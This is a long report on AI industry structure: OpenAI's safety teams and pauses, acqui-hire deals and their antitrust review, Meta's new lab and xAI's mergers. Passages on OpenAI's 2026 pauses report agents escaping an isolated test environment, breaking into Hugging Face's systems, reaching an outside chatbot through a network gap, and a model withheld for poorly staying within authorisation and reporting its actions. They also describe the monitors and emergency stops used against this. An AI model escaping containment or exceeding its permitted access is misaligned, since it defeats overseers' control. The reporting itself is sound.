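The staff had this power only because they acted together. An engineer who resigns alone over the choice of chief executive gives up a job and perhaps some shares, with little effect on the company. The letter showed each employee that most colleagues were willing to leave, and Microsoft's promise made leaving much less risky. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of what employees thought about safety, or even of how much they liked Altman.

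Control of a lab like OpenAI depends on whom its researchers will work for, and the board's legal powers mean little if almost all the researchers are ready to leave. Employees rarely have that much leverage. The DeepMind workers who objected to military contracts in 2024 were a small minority, did not threaten to leave together, and had no offer like Microsoft's to hire them all. OpenAI's safety researchers, in a similar position that year, left one or a few at a time, and the company carried on.

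### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. Because this amount was fixed, it would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI's supply grew, falling below 7 percent if the supply tripled.

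Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received its 20 percent, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, saying it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike then joined Anthropic. Sutskever, by contrast, testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he went on to found Safe Superintelligence.

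Leike's complaint is stronger evidence than the closure because it concerns a specific resource that OpenAI had promised, and it agrees with what Fortune's sources said. The closure would have meant much less if OpenAI had delivered the chips and then moved the researchers to other teams.

### Later closures

OpenAI closed two more groups over the next two years.

| Team | Its job | Closed | Where the work went |
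|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | Several other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | February 2026 | Other teams; its leader became "chief futurist" |

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, announced that the team was closing and that he was leaving OpenAI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. But he said that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that he was leaving largely because he wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI called the closure of Mission Alignment a routine reorganisation, which is believable because the team had only six or seven people and did little technical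 safety research.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over alignment research after Leike and left for Anthropic three months later. He said that OpenAI's leaders had supported the work and that a lack of support was not why he left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety had gone. If his count was right, the departures are much more worrying than the reorganisation, because OpenAI could not move work to other teams if the people who did it had left.

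### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

While OpenAI's safety teams shrank or dissolved, its board gained formal powers over safety. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman among its members. That September, it made this an independent committee that excluded Altman and could delay a model's launch, as Jay Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

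OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 could have weakened this oversight. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which can raise money more easily. An earlier plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's case arguing that the restructuring would encourage OpenAI to cut more corners on safety, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

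In the final version, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. The Foundation's stake was worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general also obtained safety conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release that company policy would otherwise allow.

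Musk's lawsuit, which asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman, changed none of this. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist reported that an antitrust claim about OpenAI's and Microsoft's fundraising was still open. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* adds that the judge had been reluctant to undo public officials' work. Those officials did more for safety oversight than the lawsuit, which mainly contributed sworn testimony from people like Sutskever.

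### The pauses of 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff tried a model that could work on a problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

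On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives scores. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety. The company had found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability, at which the framework required a pause.

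OpenAI's written promise to pause appears to have mattered, even though the company had loosened other parts of the same document. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the document so that it could relax its requirements in response to rivals, and it also stopped testing models' ability to manipulate people before release, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic had removed its own promise to pause six months before OpenAI acted on its promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios also noted that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so the promise may not last.

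Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, among the new precautions, monitoring alone adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This daily overhead, which OpenAI's engineers can measure, is separate from the 20 percent that OpenAI once promised Superalignment for research.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training exercise found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to check three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers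 to internet access.

During the pause, OpenAI also decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, although it was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

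### Safety cases and release reviews

On September 28 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning, but calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of aircraft safety cases may be hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

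OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out a fuller system with three stages. A model starts in research, where staff train and test it in isolation. It then moves to internal use, where it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. Finally, OpenAI releases it to customers. A model must pass a safety review before each move, and OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. An internal Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

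OpenAI also built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a way to stop the model into their own code. The 35 seconds can't be compared directly with the two and a half hours in September, because most of those two and a half hours passed after a person had started checking. It may matter more that the system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

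These are serious measures, but most of the evidence for them comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to emphasise how burdensome they are. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited its pause when it called for common safety standards, saying that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other labs were as careful. The race models describe this problem, but OpenAI still paused, the second time for eleven days. The models would predict much more reluctance to pause for a year.

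### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October, as training resumed, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety case programme, Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Mikita Balesni had worked on testing models for misalignment. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three said they had acted within the company's norms and that the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak.

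Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him, verbally and without details, was how he had communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In the same statement, it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the statement.

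Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its findings. The researchers feared OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to back away from METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the assessors can receive unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

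The access is still narrower than Altman promised in September, when he said independent evaluators would have ongoing access like that of employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but criticises this gap. Apollo, for instance, gets a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. The arrangement falls well short of a permanent, independent check, but it provides more evidence than the Superalignment team's critics had in 2024.

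### What a closed team is evidence of

Closing a named safety team is weak evidence that a lab is doing less safety work. OpenAI had closed all three of its teams by February 2026, but its two pauses, the withheld model and the outside assessments all came later. Spreading safety researchers among the people who train models, as Google DeepMind does, also has advantages.

The closures may still have been harmful, because the pauses followed failures that a stronger safety programme might have prevented. Models had also become far more dangerous since 2024, so OpenAI could be doing more safety work and still be further behind. Isolation, monitoring and emergency stops also limit only what a badly behaved model can do, whereas the Superalignment team, whose four-year deadline would have been July 2027, was looking for ways to make a very capable model behave well. OpenAI says that it still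 cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research.

Closing a safety team also makes its work harder to check from outside. Superalignment had named leaders, a deadline and a promised share of computing power, so Leike and others could say publicly that OpenAI had fallen short. A shortfall is harder to show once the same work is spread across a dozen other teams' budgets. The number of safety staff, the computing power used for safety research and the number of releases delayed because of test results would all be more useful than a list of teams. A list would also have missed the October dismissals, in which OpenAI lost a leader of its safety case programme but closed no team.

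## Hiring a team instead of buying the company: Microsoft, Google and Meta

In November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's whole staff, but the hiring never happened. Four months later it made a similar offer to the staff of Inflection AI, a much smaller lab, and almost all of them accepted. Microsoft also paid to license Inflection's technology, which made this the first prominent hire-and-license deal between AI companies. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have since made similar deals, and Meta has combined mass hiring with buying a large minority stake in a supplier.

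### What Microsoft paid for

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Inflection trained its own models and offered a free chatbot called Pi, designed as a friendly companion. Microsoft had already invested in the company and given it a line of credit.

On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. According to American Action Forum, a US think tank, 70 employees went with the founders. Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. Most reports give the total, $650 million. That is over $9 million for each person who moved, but Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Press reports in 2024 said the investors got back 1.1 to 1.5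 times what they had invested, a modest profit for venture capital.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, lists five parts of the deal:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees.
- Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so it could still license the same technology to others.
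- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- Microsoft promised that some of the engineers it had hired would help Inflection during a transition period.

Inflection kept Pi and its models. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi to save computing power and let users export their conversations. White said later that year that Inflection, which its founders had hoped to make a frontier lab, would no longer compete to build the next generation of models.

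Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy all of Inflection because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi, its users or its trademark. This is believable, but it also implies that the team was the most valuable part of the company.

### Why the CMA called it a merger

The CMA can review a deal if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct and the deal meets a size test. UK law defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business, so a merger can occur even if no company changes owner. Ordinary recruitment does not count as a merger. The UK Supreme Court has distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", such as equipment and staff that a firm could have acquired separately on the open market.

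To apply this distinction, the CMA first looked at Inflection's main activity before the deal, developing a consumer chatbot and the models behind it. It then looked at what Microsoft had obtained, which was nearly the whole team, the team's shared know-how and a licence to the technology. Finally, it considered whether these assets were worth more together than acquired one by one, and whether Inflection's work had continued at Microsoft.

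The CMA answered yes to both questions. AI technology becomes outdated quickly, so Inflection's code would soon have lost its value without people who could keep developing it. Microsoft gained a team that already had projects, priorities and ways of working together, so it could start on Copilot immediately. In the CMA's view, the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

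Microsoft objected that each employee had resigned and accepted an offer individually. No offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people stayed or went elsewhere. The CMA replied that the economic result was the same, because the core of the team had moved. It also noted that Microsoft's job offers depended on an agreement in which Inflection gave up its legal claims. Microsoft paid Inflection $30 million before recruiting its staff, which employers do not ordinarily do when they hire from a competitor.

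Microsoft also argued that the licence only protected its new employees from lawsuits, and that Inflection still controlled Pi's future. The transition agreement weakens this argument because Inflection's new staff needed help from people who now worked for Microsoft. This suggests that those people had taken much of the knowledge with them.

The test of size was harder to meet. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA used an alternative test, which requires the two firms to supply at least 25 percent of some product in the UK and the merger to increase that share. The CMA measured share by UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, of which Copilot and Pi each had less than 5 percent. It reached a combined share of between 60 and 70 percent by also counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's product, because Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since investing in 2019.

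The CMA's power to review the deal therefore depended heavily on Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. By this measure, a company without such a stake could have hired the same team on the same terms and avoided the review. But the CMA has wide discretion over which products and figures to use, so it might have found another measure that allowed a review.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA then considered whether losing Inflection as a competitor would let Microsoft raise prices or offer worse products. It looked at two global markets, one for consumer chatbots and one for the models that businesses use to build their own products.

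Inflection's chatbot Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots in the data and was far smaller than the ninth. Its visits hardly grew between January and April 2024, while those of many competitors grew substantially. Microsoft regularly tracked other rivals in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no sign that Microsoft was reacting to Inflection's plans.

Inflection considered emotional intelligence Pi's main advantage. Several competitors told the CMA that rival chatbots had similar abilities, and others did not know Inflection well enough to comment. Emotional intelligence also had no objective measure. Inflection's business products were at an early stage, and the potential customers whom the CMA contacted saw nothing in them that better-established suppliers could not offer.

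The CMA opened its formal inquiry into the deal on July 16 and cleared it on September 4 (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). A realistic prospect of substantial harm would have been enough to trigger a longer investigation, so the CMA evidently considered the case for harm weak.

Applying the HHI mechanically could have led to a different answer. The CMA published only ranges, but suppose that Microsoft and OpenAI together had 65 percent of visits and Pi had 1 percent. The merger would have raised the index by 2 × 65 × 1 = 130 points in a highly concentrated market, enough for the US agencies to presume harm. The internal documents are better evidence than this calculation because they show how Microsoft behaved while Inflection was still independent.

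These documents also fit the race models' prediction that removing a lab far from the frontier has little effect on the others. Microsoft had barely noticed the competitor it absorbed, so the deal was unlikely to make it slow down.

The CMA did not test for harm in the market for AI researchers. Seventy people are a small part of that market, but several deals of this size could together cause harm even if no single one does. A review that covers one deal at a time and only product markets would probably miss this.

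### The European Commission and Germany

The European Commission also thought the deal amounted to a merger, since Microsoft had acquired what it needed to take over Inflection's position in the market. The deal fell below the sales thresholds for automatic EU review, so seven member states had asked the Commission to review it. In early September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about two biotechnology companies, that the Commission could not accept such requests from countries that lacked the power to review a deal themselves. The seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter.

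Germany can review a deal because of its price, even if the start-up involved has few sales. Its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, said in November 2024 that hiring a team and licensing its technology could be a merger under German law. The price of Microsoft's deal with Inflection was high enough for review, but Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to act.

All three authorities considered the deal a merger, but only the British one could review it. Companies planning similar deals learned that hiring a team instead of buying the company offers limited protection from merger review in Europe, though a deal involving a start-up with few customers there may still escape review.

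### Inquiries in the United States

US authorities usually learn of a merger because the companies have to report it. The reporting rules date from 1976, and a hire-and-license deal can fall outside them, as Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* explains. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had designed the Inflection deal to avoid a review. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, describes a similar Justice Department inquiry into Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.AI.

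In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using these deals to get around merger review, LexisNexis reported. He saw no single rule for when hiring becomes an acquisition but was considering new guidance, according to *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), by the US law firm Mintz. In March, the FTC's top antitrust official went further, saying the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

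Politicians have also pressured the agencies. *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) calls such deals "de facto" mergers. In the accompanying letter, the three senators ask the authorities to block or reverse any that break antitrust law.

Agencies have two main ways to challenge a deal under existing law. The reporting rules require them to ignore any structure that companies chose in order to avoid reporting, and to judge the deal by its substance. They could also use Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits asset acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the companies had to report the deal.

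The second approach raises the question of whether employees count as assets. National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* summarises an argument by David Wong in the Yale Law Journal that a start-up's staff can be its most important asset, so hiring its leaders and core technical team could fall under Section 7. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, points out that the law takes future competition into account. A start-up that loses its team may lose its chance of becoming a serious competitor, even if it has few customers today.

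The CMA considers whether a business activity has moved, not whether someone has acquired property. This largely avoids the objection that hiring a team is not a merger because employers do not own their staff, who can resign the next day.

A deal between two chip companies may be the first real test of this kind of deal. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for running trained models, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* gives reported values of $17 billion and $20 billion. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid review and has sent it a formal request for information (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*).

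Nvidia can say that the licence is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists and that its engineers are free to work elsewhere. As Stanciuc notes, all this can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did. The department could seek fines but probably will not try to undo the deal. The penalty for failing to report a merger was about $53,000 a day in 2025, so a year's violation would cost about $19 million, which is roughly 0.1 percent of what Nvidia reportedly paid and hardly enough to discourage such deals.

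### Amazon's and Google's deals

Analysis Group, an economic consultancy, lists five of these deals between March 2024 and October 2025, but omits Groq and the coding start-up Windsurf. Three of these deals are useful to compare with Inflection.

| Deal | Date | Reported payment | Who moved | What happened to the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | The founders and about 66 percent of employees | The remaining staff kept working on AI agents |
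| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | The two founders and some of the researchers | It kept its chatbot app but stopped training its own large models |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers | Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest within days |

Adept, Character.AI and Inflection had all trained their own large models, and after the deals none of them remained a serious contender at the frontier. The deals may not have caused this, since training costs were rising quickly and a start-up with few paying customers might have had to give up anyway. But a founder with an offer from Google or Microsoft has less reason to look for another investor or merge with another small lab.

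Windsurf is a different case because OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. When the deal failed in July 2025, Google immediately hired Windsurf's leaders, gaining a coding team and keeping them from joining OpenAI. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, has warned that companies may hire experts to keep them from rivals rather than to use them productively. There is little reason to think that was Google's motive, since the team went to work at Google DeepMind.

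Google nevertheless fell behind in coding over the following year. If its engineers are right about the cause, a few excellent hires could not make up for management's decision to put search and chat first.

### Noam Shazeer's return and departure

Noam Shazeer's career is a good test of whether these deals secure talent. He helped invent the transformer at Google and build LaMDA, one of the company's early chatbots. In 2021 he left, frustrated by how slowly Google turned the research into products, and co-founded Character.AI.

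Google brought Shazeer back with the $2.7 billion deal of August 2024. Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) notes that several colleagues came too. Shazeer became a technical leader of the Gemini models, but left in June 2026 for OpenAI, which eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) describes as Google's chief rival.

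Attributing the whole price to Shazeer's time gives a cost of about $120 million a month, which is an overestimate because Google also received a licence and other researchers. Shazeer was at Google when Gemini 3 took the lead in November 2025, and even a small contribution to that could have been worth billions to a company of Google's size.

But the deal did not give Google lasting control of Shazeer's work. California, where Google is based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can make leaving expensive by paying employees in shares they receive over several years, but a rival can offer to replace the shares they would lose. If Google had bought Character.AI outright, it would have owned the app and the models, but Shazeer could still have resigned.

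RTTNews' *Gemini AI Project Co-Lead Noam Shazeer Leaves Google To Join OpenAI* quotes Shazeer calling the decision difficult and praising the team at Google, but he gives no reason for leaving in the statement. A second DeepMind researcher, a Nobel laureate, announced a departure within 48 hours. Google's shares fell more than 5 percent the following Monday, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the two departures. Investors seem to have thought that the two researchers mattered a great deal to the lab, or that their leaving revealed a wider problem there.

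One departure cannot show that such deals generally fail. Suleyman was still Microsoft's top AI executive in January 2026, nearly two years after leaving Inflection. Retention figures for whole teams would be much better evidence, but the companies do not publish them.

### The case for letting companies hire

The companies argue that hiring is a normal part of competition. Microsoft told the CMA that recruiting from rivals is an important part of a free labour market, and gave examples of AI experts who left established firms for start-ups that became strong competitors. An Nvidia spokesperson called the Groq deal an example of "the American system working as designed", saying it promotes innovation and rewards entrepreneurs.

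This view has some merit. Anthropic exists because OpenAI's staff were free to leave, and a rule that made hiring difficult could protect the largest labs from newcomers. Investors may also be more willing to fund a risky start-up if they expect to recover some of their money should it fail. Inflection's researchers gained access to far more money and computing power than a small company could offer.

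These arguments are strongest when people move one at a time. When a large company pays a start-up to let most of its team go, the labour market gains little beyond what individual offers could provide, and customers may lose an independent supplier. Large payments to investors also let the richest companies outbid others for whole teams, including start-ups that would have used those teams to compete.

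Hiring a team can concentrate talent or spread it, depending on who is hiring. If a leading lab takes a start-up's best researchers, fewer companies have the skills needed to build frontier models. A company that has fallen behind spreads those skills when it recruits from the leaders, and may become a competitor again, as Meta tried to do in 2025.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta had plenty of money and computing power in early 2025, but its models were falling behind. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) says the "real wake-up call" came when the Chinese lab DeepSeek overtook Meta in open models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then took personal charge of catching up.

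In June 2025 Meta paid nearly $15 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $30 billion. Scale hired contractors to write and grade the examples that labs use to train their models. Its founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. The shares carried no voting rights, so Meta did not have to report the purchase under the US rule for voting securities.

Some of Scale's largest customers were Meta's competitors, and they did not want a supplier half-owned by Meta to see what they were training their models to do. Within days, the press reported that Google planned to end its work with Scale, and OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its own. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14 percent of its staff.

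The damage to other labs was probably short-lived. By 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm, named Mercor, Surge and Handshake as the three established suppliers of such data, each with more than $1 billion in annualised revenue, and counted several fast-growing newcomers. Many firms can recruit experts to write training examples, so labs could replace Scale much more easily than they could replace a chip supplier. Meta had paid $15 billion for a company that quickly lost much of its business, which suggests that it mainly wanted Wang and some of his colleagues.

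Meta has had less success buying a company outright. China's government forced it to unwind a $2 billion deal for Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that builds AI agents. *Why Google Star AI Researcher Joined OpenAI* (The Information, June 2026) covered the order.

### Superintelligence Labs and the cuts at FAIR

At the end of June 2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to AIwire (2025), it combined the team behind the Llama models, some infrastructure groups and FAIR, Meta's older research group. Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "coming into sight". The memo also named eleven new recruits, most of them from OpenAI.

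*Meta's superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering* (Brodsky) says that Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million in total. Even so, Wired reported in August 2025 that at least three recruits had already left, and that two of them had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month.

That same month Meta reorganised again. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* describes four teams, including FAIR and TBD Lab, where Wang led the development of Meta's main models. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the organisation. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab, which continued to hire. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to make decisions.

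FAIR had published its research openly since 2013, so the cuts moved Meta further from open-ended science and towards building one line of models. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, left soon afterwards to start AMI Labs. This internal merger had a clearer downside than Google's, because Meta was dismissing experienced researchers while paying new ones extraordinary sums.

### What the new lab produced

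Meta released the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* calls it the first step in a series of larger models. Fortune (2026) reported that the team had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods, and that Meta said Muse Spark matched its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

In October Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, two points below Claude Opus 5.5. It led on a test of legal work but trailed Claude and GPT-6 Astra on a health test. The article lists GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis published a score of 57 for it in late October, so Meta's model was probably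 third at best.

By mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models that scored higher than Meta's, but Meta remains competitive on price. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember, which matches the best score of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost.

Meta went from a disappointing model to one near the frontier in about 16 months. This is the best support for the companies' argument that hiring promotes competition, because customers gained another strong supplier. But the effect of the recruits is hard to separate from that of Meta's computing power, because Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of electricity.

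In Gan's model, the same success makes everyone less safe, provided that Meta is close enough to the leaders to affect their decisions.

### Meta's retreat from open models and its return

Meta had been the most prominent American defender of open models. Zuckerberg began to retreat from that position in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model.

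Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that a few institutions should control it. Mion (2026), in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, notes his emphasis on empowering individuals. Zuckerberg promised to resume open releases and planned independent oversight of Meta's release decisions, according to InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026).

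Hadshar and Davidson make a similar argument about power when they oppose a single Western AGI project. But Meta also has a commercial reason to favor open models. It earns most of its money from advertising, so a free model that lowers the price of AI hurts OpenAI and Anthropic more than it hurts Meta.

On October 15, Meta kept the promise about open releases by releasing Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), of which it uses 42 billion at a time. It can run on two high-end desktop computers. The licence lets many developers use it for free but limits some commercial uses. Muse Spark Open belongs to an older generation than Muse Wonder, so Meta has only partly returned to openness.

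### Meta's safety framework

Meta updated its safety framework on the day it released Muse Spark. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers severe risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human oversight. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, Meta also promised to publish safety reports.

The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 was a serious test of the framework. Meta (2026) found that the model reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards were added, though not for loss of control. Meta then added several layers of protection, judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower", and released the model. This is how a framework should work, but Meta tested the model and judged the results itself.

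Open releases make such safeguards harder to rely on. A company can monitor and filter requests to a model on its own servers, but not on someone else's computer, and users can often undo a model's safety training by training it further. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the model but said the full evaluation report would follow "soon". This order matters more for an open model, because Meta cannot recall downloaded copies if the full report reveals a problem.

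## xAI's mergers with X, SpaceX and Cursor

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He then merged it with his social network X, sold the combined company to his rocket company SpaceX, and had SpaceX buy Cursor, a start-up that makes AI coding software.

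Musk already controlled both companies in each of the first two deals, so the number of independent frontier labs stayed the same, as it did when Google merged Brain and DeepMind. The deals changed who pays for Grok, xAI's line of models. The Cursor deal brought in an outside company and led a rival lab to announce that it would stop supplying Cursor with models.

### The reasons for the three deals

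| Deal | Completed | Value | Stated reason | Financial reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI bought X | March 2025 | $113 billion for the combined company | Data for Grok | X gained a fast-growing parent |
| SpaceX bought xAI | February 2026 | $1.25 trillion for the combined company | Data centres in orbit | xAI had large debts and losses |
| SpaceX bought Cursor | August 2026 | $60 billion | Computing power and better coding models | SpaceX gained a product with billions in sales |

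The case for buying X rested on its data. SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says that Grok can draw on about 350 million X posts a day in real time, which keeps its answers current. But xAI hardly needed to own X for this, because Musk could have had X license the data to xAI. The merger also tied the lab to X's finances. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the merged company had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses.

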